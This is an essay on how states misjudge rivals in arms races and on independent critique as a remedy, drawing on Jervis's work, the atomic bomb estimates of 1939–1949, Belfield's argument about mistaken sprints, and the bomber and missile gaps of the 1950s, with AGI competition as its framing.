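# Misjudging Rivals in Arms Races, and Independent Critique as a Remedy

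## How states misjudge their rivals, and what independent critique is

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up their weapons, each because of what it believes the others have or intend. Those beliefs are often wrong. American officials in the 1950s credited the Soviet Union with far more bombers and missiles than it had, though a few years earlier most of them had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to come later than it did. Such errors are called misperceptions, and they can make a rival look stronger or weaker, or more or less hostile, than it is. Some governments have tried to guard against them through independent critique, which assigns people who are not responsible for an assessment to test its assumptions. The subject is topical again because governments and companies now cite what a rival is doing to justify fast work on artificial general intelligence (AGI),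 meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans.

A state's beliefs about a rival concern either what the rival can do (its capability) or what it means to do (its intentions). Analysts can count aircraft, but they have to infer intentions, which are not always definite. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) uses "intention" to cover how a state feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies, and the state's own leaders may not know how they would act in some of them.

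### The image of the adversary

Leaders interpret news about a rival through an image of the adversary, a simplified mental model of what the rival wants, fears and can do. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of how such images form and persist in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976, new edition 2017) and several related articles. His first hypothesis is that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident. Jervis drew partly on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some with mismatched suits and colours, such as a red spade. Viewers needed to look longer to identify the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones. After correctly identifying one, they spotted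 the next much faster.

Jervis compares statesmen to working scientists, who explain away odd readings every day because they would get nowhere if they investigated all of them. Doing this is not a sign of a closed mind. In his reading, Winston Churchill was no more open-minded about Hitler than Neville Chamberlain was. Each man fitted every German move to his own hypothesis, and Churchill's was correct. If Jervis is right, we cannot tell whether a statesman's image of a rival is accurate by watching how he treats evidence.

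States are slow to correct their misjudgments of rivals. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982/83), Jervis argues that most evidence is ambiguous and that only dramatic events shake a settled image, perhaps after the situation has slipped out of control. He therefore thinks people who regard a rival as an aggressor are wrong when they say, as they usually do, that the rival could easily prove them mistaken. Overconfidence makes the problem worse. In laboratory tests, when people gave ranges that they were 90 per cent sure contained the right answer, the ranges contained it only about 75 per cent of the time.

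States often misjudge rivals through mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons as they would in its place. In October 1962, American leaders were surprised to discover Soviet missiles in Cuba because they had thought it was obvious to everyone that the United States would not tolerate them. They believed, correctly in Jervis's view, that Soviet leaders avoided high risks, but they missed that the move might not look risky to those leaders. In 1950, as American forces advanced through North Korea, American leaders did not intend to threaten China from there and thought this was obvious. Chinese leaders feared that threat, and China entered the war.

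Observers also see a rival as more centralised and deliberate than it is. They know little of the bargaining, muddle and disobedience behind a foreign government's policy, so they imagine a rational plan that would explain the result, though they know that no such plan would explain their own government's conduct. Jervis's example is the dispute between Germany and the United States over Samoa in the late 1880s. Agents on the spot behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's were carrying out official policy, so each grew more suspicious of the other.

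British fears of the German air force in the 1930s show people inferring intention from capability, among other mistakes. Much of the British elite believed that Germany would open a war by destroying London from the air. Jervis reports that they overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25. Nearly all the analyses extrapolated from a few raids on London in the First World War, and nobody produced a competing study or tried another method. Germany had in fact designed its air force mainly to support ground troops, and on Jervis's account had neither the doctrine nor the aircraft for strategic bombing (he notes that the historian Williamson Murray partly disagreed). The British then treated high estimates of German air strength as evidence of German aims, reasoning that a country building more than its defence required must be aggressive. Germany was aggressive, but this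 was a bad argument for thinking so. Churchill, who was right about Hitler's intentions, told his countrymen in 1936 that Germany had specialised in long-distance bombers.

Jervis doubts that these were innocent errors. The Royal Air Force was a separate service because of the belief that strategic bombing worked, so it had reason to assume that the Germans believed this too. Supporters of appeasement could cite the estimates to argue that war would be too destructive, and opponents could cite them to demand more British aircraft. Since all three groups could use the mistaken estimates, few of their members had any reason to check them.

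### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Misjudging a rival's intentions matters so much because of the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes this as a situation in which policies that increase one state's security tend to decrease that of others. Missiles built for protection can also cover an attack, and a neighbouring state cannot tell which purpose their owner has in mind. Two accounts of how conflict grows start from opposite assumptions about the neighbour's intentions.

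| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival mainly wants | Security | Gains at others' expense |
| The characteristic error | Each side overrates the other's hostility | The aggressor underrates its opponents' strength or resolve |
| How the conflict grows | Defensive steps on each side provoke the other | The aggressor pushes on because it expects little resistance |
| The policy that follows | Reassure the rival and avoid arms that look menacing | Arm, and make the will to fight unmistakable |
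| The risk if the rival is of the other kind | An aggressor takes restraint for weakness | A frightened state takes firmness for a threat |

Jervis thought that the two camps in the Cold War fundamentally disagreed about a question of fact, what the Soviet Union intended, though their arguments could sound like ones about morality or method. He complained that the spiral theorists of his day assumed it was a basically satisfied power acting out of fear, and supplied little or no evidence. His complaint means that a government cannot learn from either model which kind of rival it faces, not that the deterrence model is right. The government has to find this out by other means before it can choose between two opposite policies.

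Arms purchases, the evidence governments most often cite, are a poor guide to a rival's intentions. An aggressor buys missiles to win a war and a frightened state buys them to avoid losing one, so the purchase fits either explanation. People tend to notice only that it fits the one they already believe. When the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway in 1940, they concluded that the ships were trying to break through the blockade into the Atlantic. An invasion fleet would have taken the same course up to that point, so the sighting was not evidence for a breakout over an invasion, and the attack on Norway surprised both countries. Hitler's early demands were also ambiguous. As long as he claimed only ethnically German areas, his conduct fitted both unlimited ambition and a wish to unite the Germans. His takeover of Czechoslovakia fitted only unlimited ambition,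 and it changed the appeasers' minds.

States also treat a rival's arms purchases as a sign of aggression without applying the same reasoning to their own, according to *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, Domsalla's collection of extracts from Jervis's 1976 book. In the same extracts, Jervis recommends that people debating policy ask what behaviour by the adversary they would accept as evidence against their own interpretation, and work out how the adversary would respond to a chosen policy if that interpretation were wrong.

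The two models deal mainly with errors about hostility and resolve. Jack Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) also separates misperceptions of capabilities from misperceptions of intentions, and those about an adversary from those about third states. Theodore Roosevelt misjudged a third state in 1907–08, when he played up the tension between the United States and Japan in the hope that Britain would restrain the Japanese. According to Jervis, the British decided instead that Washington needed the warning.

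The direction of an error also matters, though its effects vary. A government that underrates an opponent's strength may start a war it cannot win. One that overrates it may arm in haste or, like the British appeasers, give way to a threat the opponent cannot carry out, which Jervis calls self-deterrence. Overrating an opponent's hostility can feed a spiral. Jervis (1988) adds that in the last stages of a deep conflict, leaders may come to see war as inevitable and strike first to limit the damage.

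### Races without error

Arms races can also happen without misjudgment, because even states that read the evidence correctly can't verify each other's intentions. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* treats spirals that stem from the security dilemma as a separate type, in which a state acts "deliberately and wittingly".

An invented example shows how fear can rise without bias. Suppose that a government puts the chance that its neighbour is an aggressor at 30 per cent. It thinks that an aggressor would order new missiles with probability 0.9, and a merely frightened state with probability 0.6. The neighbour orders missiles. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is an aggressor becomes

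0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39.

The government has made no mistake, yet it is more afraid than before. If it orders missiles in reply, the neighbour can make the same calculation. Had the neighbour held back, the estimate would have dropped to about 10 per cent, so restraint can be more informative than arming. But restraint is safe only for a state that can withstand being wrong about the other side. Jervis argues that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones, since a state that wants only safety can then buy weapons that an aggressor would not.

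A government may also lean towards suspicion on purpose. Jervis believed that leaders imagine hostility more often than they miss it, though this was his impression from history, not a count. He did not conclude that they should always correct for this tendency. They have to weigh the probability and harm of a needless arms race against the probability and harm of trusting an enemy. Trusting an enemy may carry the greater expected harm even when a needless race is more likely.

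Charles Glaser answered the objection in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) by asking whether arming was a state's best policy in its actual circumstances, rather than whether a race took place or ended in war. He called a build-up poorly matched to those circumstances suboptimal arming. A state may have no better choice than to race, even when racing is dangerous, and then its situation is to blame. If a better choice existed, it makes sense to look for the misperception or domestic interest that kept the government from taking it. Those are also the cases in which a critic inside the government could have made a difference.

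### Forms of independent critique

Jervis first advises governments to state their assumptions openly. Before events occur, leaders should write down what they believe about the adversary and what they therefore expect it to do. Otherwise they will not know what ought to surprise them.

Jervis also wanted governments to keep people and agencies from tying their main task, political future or identity to one theory of the adversary, because those who do will not look carefully at evidence for another. Allen Dulles, a former director of the CIA, claimed that an intelligence service could largely avoid bending the facts if it was not committed to any policy or weapon. Jervis replied that the CIA had its own stake in a view of the Cold War that made espionage and subversion important.

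Jervis's remaining advice is to apply alternative images of the rival. Since one person can seldom do this alone, he recommends that leaders build conflicting biases into the process by using devil's advocates, people or offices assigned to argue against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the argument. He suspected that advocates who did believe it would do better, a point that later experiments have tested. Someone assigned in 1941 to prove that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor might have made the attack less of a surprise. In 1962, he thought, only someone trying to show that the Soviet Union would take great risks would have been likely to notice that several ships bound for Cuba had unusually large hatches and were riding high in the water, a sign of bulky but light cargo such as missiles. Both examples have the benefit of hindsight, since an advocate assigned to a false theory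 would also have found suggestive details.

Competitive analysis gives the same evidence to two separate teams and compares their conclusions. The best-known attempt is the Team B exercise of 1976, in which outside experts reassessed Soviet strategic aims. Nobody in Britain tested the bomb-damage figures of the 1930s this way. A red team challenges a plan or an assessment, often by reasoning as the adversary would, which makes it the most direct check on mirror imaging. Jervis made a similar suggestion, that every government might set up an office to reconstruct the other side's view of the world. He notes that the British tried this with some success during the Second World War.

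In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), Alexander George proposed a system for the whole circle of advisers, in which officials with different views argue in front of the leader and someone with no stake in the outcome manages the debate. He thought the advocates also needed comparable access to information, staff and influence, and enough time for debate, or the strongest department would simply win.

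Giving this work to separate people should help somewhat, because officials who meet awkward facts one at a time can adjust their views slightly to fit each one or dismiss it as unimportant. Jervis observed that the same facts are much harder to absorb when they arrive together, and a critic assigned to collect them can present them that way. He conceded that such safeguards take resources from other work and increase dissension. Jervis (1977), in *Minimizing Misperception*, also warns that no formula can tell a government which image of a rival is right, and that the interpretation that best fits the available evidence may be wrong. A well-conducted critique can therefore still reach the wrong conclusion, which makes it hard to judge any of these methods by the outcome of a single case.

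## The atomic bomb: a German race that did not exist and a Soviet one that was underrated

Between 1939 and 1949 the US government overestimated Germany's atomic work and underestimated the Soviet Union's. It raced to build a bomb before Germany, which had no programme to build one, and then expected the first Soviet bomb to come years later than it did.

### The fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, releasing energy that might power a bomb. In a letter of 2 August 1939, reprinted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, the physicists Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that one such bomb, carried into a port by boat, "might very well destroy the whole port". The American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that work went slowly until findings in 1940 and 1941 showed that a bomb was feasible.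 Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942. It was a sprint, meaning a crash programme to obtain a technology before a rival who is believed to be pursuing it too.

They had good reasons to believe it. German scientists had discovered fission, and, as the Nuclear Museum notes, the country still had physicists such as Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Germany also had a uranium project. The Army Ordnance Office took it over in September 1939 and got physicists released from military service, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

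American fears peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs would be ready. Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He was mirror imaging, assuming that German physicists had seen the same possibilities and that their government had acted on them. The conclusion also suited him, because he wanted the American programme to move faster.

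### What Germany decided in 1942

Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, describe how Germany was meanwhile giving the work less priority. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army reviewed the uranium project in February 1942 and handed it back to the civilian Reich Research Council. By June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, had concluded that developing a bomb was futile, and he started the V-2 rocket programme instead. The rockets cost about 2 billion marks and the wartime uranium work about 10 million.

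Cameron Reed, one of the three, also reviewed the latest book by Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project. In *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), he describes the months from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 as pivotal for both countries. The Germans judged a bomb too difficult to make during the war, while the Americans expanded their programme because a bomb might be decisive in a long war.

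Historians still argue over whether the German scientists tried to build a bomb. Walker says it depends on what "try" means. In his view, the Nazi state never made the necessary industrial effort, but the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues agree about the state but not about the scientists. They point out that the Army's report of February 1942 contained no work on the physics of an explosive, only an early sketch of a runaway reactor. Nobody in Germany had produced an equivalent of the March 1940 memorandum in which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, explained how a bomb would work. Popp and colleagues think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and that it might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944 only if a determined project had begun by about mid-1940.

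The Germans misjudged the Americans as well. In August 1945 the British were holding ten leading German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recording them. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) reproduces their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg first guessed that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities.

### What the Allies knew, and when

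In Britain, Peierls read the German physics journals during the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme to build a bomb. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people whom a bomb project would have needed. Popp and colleagues think that the Americans probably never studied this literature systematically. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), the British knew in the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb. By the end of that year, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no progress. It could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb required.

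Anyone who still feared a German bomb could discount all this as deception. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, examined a newly published German paper that, taken at face value, meant the Germans were far behind. He cautioned that the Germans might be feigning ignorance. Heisenberg later claimed that he had tried to tell Allied scientists, through the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, that the Germans were not building a bomb. Reed thinks the Allies would probably have taken such a message for disinformation and worked harder.

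General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, demanded more proof than intelligence gathered from a distance could hope to provide. In January 1944 he told the British that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely, but he would not accept this as final while reports that Germany had enough raw material remained unexplained.

The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies to examine German nuclear work. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a large collection of papers at the university, including correspondence with Heisenberg. From these he concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves was apparently not fully convinced until the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists in the spring of 1945.

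Goudsmit also concluded that the Germans had not understood how a bomb would work. Walker, in the chapter *Oversimplifications* (2024), blames this conclusion on misleading documents and Goudsmit's own prejudices. Popp and colleagues take a view closer to Goudsmit's.

### Why the programme continued

By the time Alsos reported, the programme no longer depended on the German threat. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but in June he described the race in the past tense. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 that summer, and Popp and colleagues judge that the cost and momentum were by then too great for anyone to consider stopping. Japan had also become a target. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they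 had Japan in mind rather than Germany. The bomb was first meant to deter a German one, but it became a weapon to use against Japan, which had no serious bomb programme. Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, ten weeks before the first American test.

The CERN Courier reports that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to carry on, though Germany was plainly losing the war. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British delegation, left in December 1944. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat stayed for another eight months. In later interviews he said that the size of the American effort had soon made him doubt that Germany could match it, but he had worried that the Germans might find a shortcut. When James Chadwick, the head of the delegation, told him of an intelligence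 report that the Germans were not working on a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave within days. American security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviets, and he could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

The project may also have partly pushed Rotblat out, according to his biographer, Andrew Brown, whose view Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and after a dispute over French scientists, Chadwick had an interest in removing non-British members of his team. Rotblat's wife and family were also trapped in Poland. In 1985 Rotblat warned that he had left out personal matters, which he said were not unimportant. None of this contradicts his account of the German news, but it makes him a less clear example of a scientist who stopped when the reason for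 the work disappeared.

### The Soviet bomb

After the war, American analysts had to estimate when the Soviet Union would get a bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) and a collection of declassified documents edited for the National Security Archive (Burr, 2009) give the analysts' successive estimates.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
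| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | "between 1950 and 1953" |
| 15 December 1947 | "almost certain" not before 1951 | "doubtful" before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | mid-1950, "remotely possible" | mid-1953, "most probable" |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. An American weather plane collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific on 3 September. On 20 September, while other officials were confirming that the debris came from a bomb, analysts at the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the test three days later.

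Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months" about when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb. This was roughly true of the earliest date it had thought possible. But in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that he sent Truman in July 1948, he had called mid-1953 the most probable date, which was wrong by nearly four years.

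The analysts had relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little high-grade uranium ore in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain had also bought up much of the supply elsewhere. But the Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals by 1946. The best clue came from an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported in January 1947 that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no likely use except in making uranium metal. The analysts calculated that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of the metal a month, then set the figure aside because the estimated ore reserves were too small for that output.

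A July 1949 estimate in the National Security Archive's collection explained away another sign, a finished Soviet plant that looked like one for extracting plutonium. The estimate allowed for the plant in its earliest date for a Soviet bomb but suggested that the Soviets might have built it "before they had anything to extract".

The analysts also erred by assuming, from American experience, that the Soviets would need at least as long as the Manhattan Project had taken. The Soviets had the project's published history, their own spies' reports and the knowledge that a bomb would work. Compton had also used the American programme as his model in 1942, but he overrated the Germans, while the CIA underrated the Soviets. Mirror imaging can therefore produce errors in either direction.

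The office was better at judging Soviet intentions. Its most consistent message in those years was that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury says later research has confirmed this. He adds that none of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt mainly with the Soviet bomb.

### Belfield's mistaken sprint

In *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), the existential-risk researcher Haydn Belfield presented the Manhattan Project and the American missile build-up of the late 1950s as cautionary examples of mistaken sprints. He argued that the United States would probably not have sprinted for the bomb if scientists had not campaigned for the project and joined it. They did so to forestall a German bomb, but Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious wartime programmes. So the scientists' main effect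 was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, since a peacetime government would have struggled to justify spending 0.4 per cent of GDP in the peak year. Belfield speculated that international control might have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953.

Belfield wrote for people in AI who might one day support a sprint against a supposed Chinese project. He advised them to make sure they really were in a race, to be wary of secrecy, and to remember that a sprint cannot succeed without experts. In a discussion below the essay, he added that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one.

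A commenter objected that Belfield was judging the scientists with hindsight, since they did not know what Germany was doing and a murderous totalitarian state might have got the bomb first. Belfield replied that he had already called them "arguably right, ex ante". The wording is firmer in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a version of the argument for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which calls them "surely right" in 1942, given their limited intelligence. Belfield thinks accurate information would still have been valuable then, and finds it telling that the work continued after the information came.

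Suppose, for illustration, that a sprint does 1 unit of harm whatever Germany is doing, that a German monopoly would do 20, and that the sprint would certainly prevent it. Then the sprint is worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb is above 5 per cent. A government that put the chance at 10 per cent in 1942 should have gone ahead, and one that put it at 2 per cent in 1944 should have stopped. If the harm is mainly the money and labour used, though, most of that had already been spent by late 1944, and an even smaller chance would have justified finishing. But the harm Belfield counts is the early arrival of nuclear weapons, which still lay ahead, so on his view the case for stopping grew as the German threat shrank. The objection is therefore a much better defence of the decision of 1942 than of the decision to continue.

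Another commenter could not see how anyone would have argued for delay during a total war. Belfield answered that Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all looked at the cost and decided against a crash program, so restraint was the normal choice. But none of them had America's spare resources, so their decisions are weak evidence of what the United States would have done without the scientists.

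### Checking the history

Belfield relied mainly on two books, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and *The Doomsday Machine* by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner. His central claim, that Germany was not racing, agrees with the historians, but his explanation is less well supported. He writes that Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942, whereas Popp and colleagues say the Army had withdrawn months earlier from a project that had never been a bomb programme. Two of the three reasons he gives for Germany not pursuing a bomb, the time needed and the shortage of materials and labour, match their account and Reed's. Neither account includes his third reason, that Heisenberg could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. Nor does either support the flattering story that German physicists held back on principle. Reed, following Walker, traces that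 story to Farm Hall, where the scientists began to construct it after hearing about Hiroshima. Popp and colleagues leave open whether some kept their distance from the regime.

The scientists' regrets were also more qualified than Belfield suggests. Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling in 1954 that signing the letter to Roosevelt was the "one great mistake" of his life, but added that the danger of a German bomb gave some justification. National Geographic (2017) quotes him writing in a Japanese magazine in 1952, "I did not see any other way out." His biographer Jürgen Neffe says Einstein most deplored the bomb's use on Japan, since Germany was the only target he would have condoned. The Bulletin article also attributes the "greatest mistake" remark to Szilárd, but cites no statement by him. Vice's *Einstein's Letter to President Roosevelt* reprints a passage in which Einstein said that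 neither he nor Szilárd would have taken part had they known the fear of a German bomb was unjustified.

Belfield's estimate that the sprint brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade is a guess. He supports it partly by saying that the Soviets could catch up in four years only because of immense espionage. Burr, citing the historian David Holloway, says espionage saved them a year or two. Without spies, the Soviets might therefore have had a bomb by 1951, though the American bomb would still have spurred them on and shown that one could be built.

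The selection of cases limits the argument more than any of these details, because cases chosen for being overestimates cannot show how often governments overestimate. A commenter pointed out that both of Belfield's main examples were overestimates, while underestimates got a brief mention and did not affect his conclusions. One of those underestimates was the Soviet bomb, which he says the Americans expected to take a decade. The declassified estimates were somewhat closer to the actual date, at four to seven years from 1946.

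Belfield agreed. He wrote that the essay would be inadequate as a claim about the overall pattern, since he had not defined the full set of cases and critics could accuse him of "selecting on the dependent variable", or choosing cases by their outcome. He suspected that overestimates were more common, because of paranoia and because military and industrial interests gain funding from them, but he called this an open question. He had meant the essay as "a cautionary tale" that would lead someone to check whether a rival was really sprinting. If the Americans had made the same check in 1947 and taken the calcium figures from Bitterfeld seriously, they would have learned that they had less time than they thought.

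## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1954–1961

In the 1950s, American intelligence estimates twice suggested that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range nuclear forces, first in heavy bombers and then in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Neither Soviet lead existed. Both times, analysts had seen a few weapons and estimated the rest from what they thought Soviet factories could produce and Soviet leaders would want.

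### From ten aircraft to seven hundred

The Bison, a four-engined jet that seemed comparable to the American B-52, first appeared at Moscow's May Day parade in 1954. At an air display the next year, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bisons around the reviewing stand in different formations. Arms Control Wonk (2012) says the bombers went over six times. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. No air force can fly all its planes at once, so 20 in the air implied an inventory of up to 40.

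In March 1956 a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, put the Soviet force at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, which were turboprop heavy bombers. It forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The force would have had to grow by about 15 aircraft a month for three and a half years to reach that total.

Nobody had observed production at that rate. The drafters admitted in their foreword that the evidence was incomplete and that they had relied partly on judgments of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They reasoned that these leaders would insist on being able to strike American nuclear forces, would have to depend mainly on aircraft until 1959, and would therefore build many long-range bombers. They were also mirror imaging when they expected the Soviets to progress from a copy of the American B-29 to something like the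 B-52, as the Americans had, although the Soviet air force had traditionally existed to support armies. The drafters did warn in the foreword that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, and the Soviets had done so by the late 1950s.

The CIA's U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956 (National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, *U-2 Mission*). That month they photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers. The agency's analysts then used U-2 photographs of aircraft factories to lower the production estimates, according to former CIA estimator Raymond Garthoff in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son, lists the 1957 and 1958 forecasts, which include tankers.

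| Year | Forecast of March 1956 | Forecast of 1957 | Forecast of 1958 | Actual heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | – | 150–250 | 100–125 | At most 150, plus about 50 tankers |
| 1959 | 700 | 250–450 | 100–150 | As above |
| 1960 | – | 400–600 | 100–200 | As above |
| 1961 | – | 400–600 | 150–250 | As above |

Garthoff gives only the highest number the Soviets ever had, so the last column is a ceiling, not a count for each year.

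### How the missile forecasts were made

The first missile forecasts were fairly accurate. Estimates written between October 1954 and March 1957 put the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. Then the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Garthoff calls the agencies' reaction "somewhat panicked". In December they changed the expected date to 1958 or 1959 and, by his account, forecast 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

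*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), by two CIA officers, describes how the agencies later gave up the idea of a crash programme while still forecasting hundreds of missiles. The most important estimate was *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the US Intelligence Board approved in February 1960 and the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. Its drafters first calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging the bases of Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. They saw no sign of the crash programme this would take, and thought Soviet leaders would not pay for one that still left the United States able to retaliate. They therefore forecast a smaller but still substantial force of 140 to 200. The low end matched the output of one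 factory and the high end the output of two.

At that point nobody had identified a single operational launch site. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and this was the analysts' best evidence of plans to deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was bulky and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to build very few and wait for its successor.

Parkinson and Potter compare the forecasts with the number of launchers that later analysis established.

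| Mid-year | NIE of February 1960 | Air Force view, February 1960 | NIE of June 1961 | Army and Navy view, June 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | "a few" | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |

### The services' dissents

The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the range that the other agencies accepted. It disagreed with them about later years because it viewed Soviet intentions differently. Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, agreed that the Soviets were not running a crash programme, but he believed that they wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until they had it. He therefore expected them to have 640 launchers in 1963 and 880 in 1964.

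High estimates also suited the Air Force because it operated the bombers that Soviet missiles would threaten, and it would operate most of the land-based missiles the United States built in reply.

The Army and Navy gave lower figures, and the gap between the services widened. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show that in 1960 the Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have 50 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, while the CIA expected 150 and the Air Force 200. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief argued that his colleagues had dismissed the direct evidence as insufficient, though much of it consisted of searches that had found nothing, and that ignoring those searches led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

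A rough calculation supports his point. It assumes that photographs cover 30 per cent of the territory where launch complexes might be, that they show every complex in that area, and that the Soviets placed their complexes at random. The photographs would then miss a single complex 70 per cent of the time. If there were ten, they would miss all of them less than 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). Finding nothing would therefore be about 25 times as likely with one complex as with ten. The Soviets could have hidden their sites or avoided the areas the U-2 covered, so the real evidence was weaker than this, but it still favoured a small programme.

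The CIA's analysts found another reason for doubt when they asked American contractors what deploying missiles involved. They concluded that a force of 500 would have needed up to half a million construction workers. Gaps in the U-2's coverage could explain why no launch sites had been seen, but not why there was no sign of work on that scale. Using the American programme as a model had misled the bomber analysts, but it helped here because the CIA used it to estimate what a large programme would look like, not to judge whether the Soviets wanted one.

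The Air Force replied that the searches were missing the sites. It had a long list of suspected locations but did not share it until an interagency committee, chaired by an Air Force colonel, asked for the evidence. A working group then assessed about 95 locations and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. It rated four others as possible, including Plesetsk, which turned out to be a missile base.

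The Army and Navy also had a stake in the estimates, because they competed with the Air Force for money and the Navy was building its own missile submarines. Parkinson and Potter observe that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. The Army and Navy were also late to adopt their low figures. In February 1960 both still expected about 140 Soviet missiles on launchers in mid-1961, 35 times the true number.

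### Two outside panels

In 1957 the Eisenhower administration asked a committee of outside experts, first chaired by H. Rowan Gaither, how to defend the country against nuclear attack. The Gaither panel reported on 7 November, four days after the Soviets launched their second Sputnik. It warned that Strategic Air Command could be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet missiles by 1959, and recommended building many more American missiles. Although its members did not work for the intelligence agencies, their task was to plan a defence rather than test the forecasts of the threat, and their report made the alarm worse and gave it the authority of outside experts.

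The CIA had its own outside panel, which tested the forecasts. Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft chaired it, and its members included engineers and officers working on American missiles. In November 1958 the panel expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, they had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, and the next joint estimates adopted that view.

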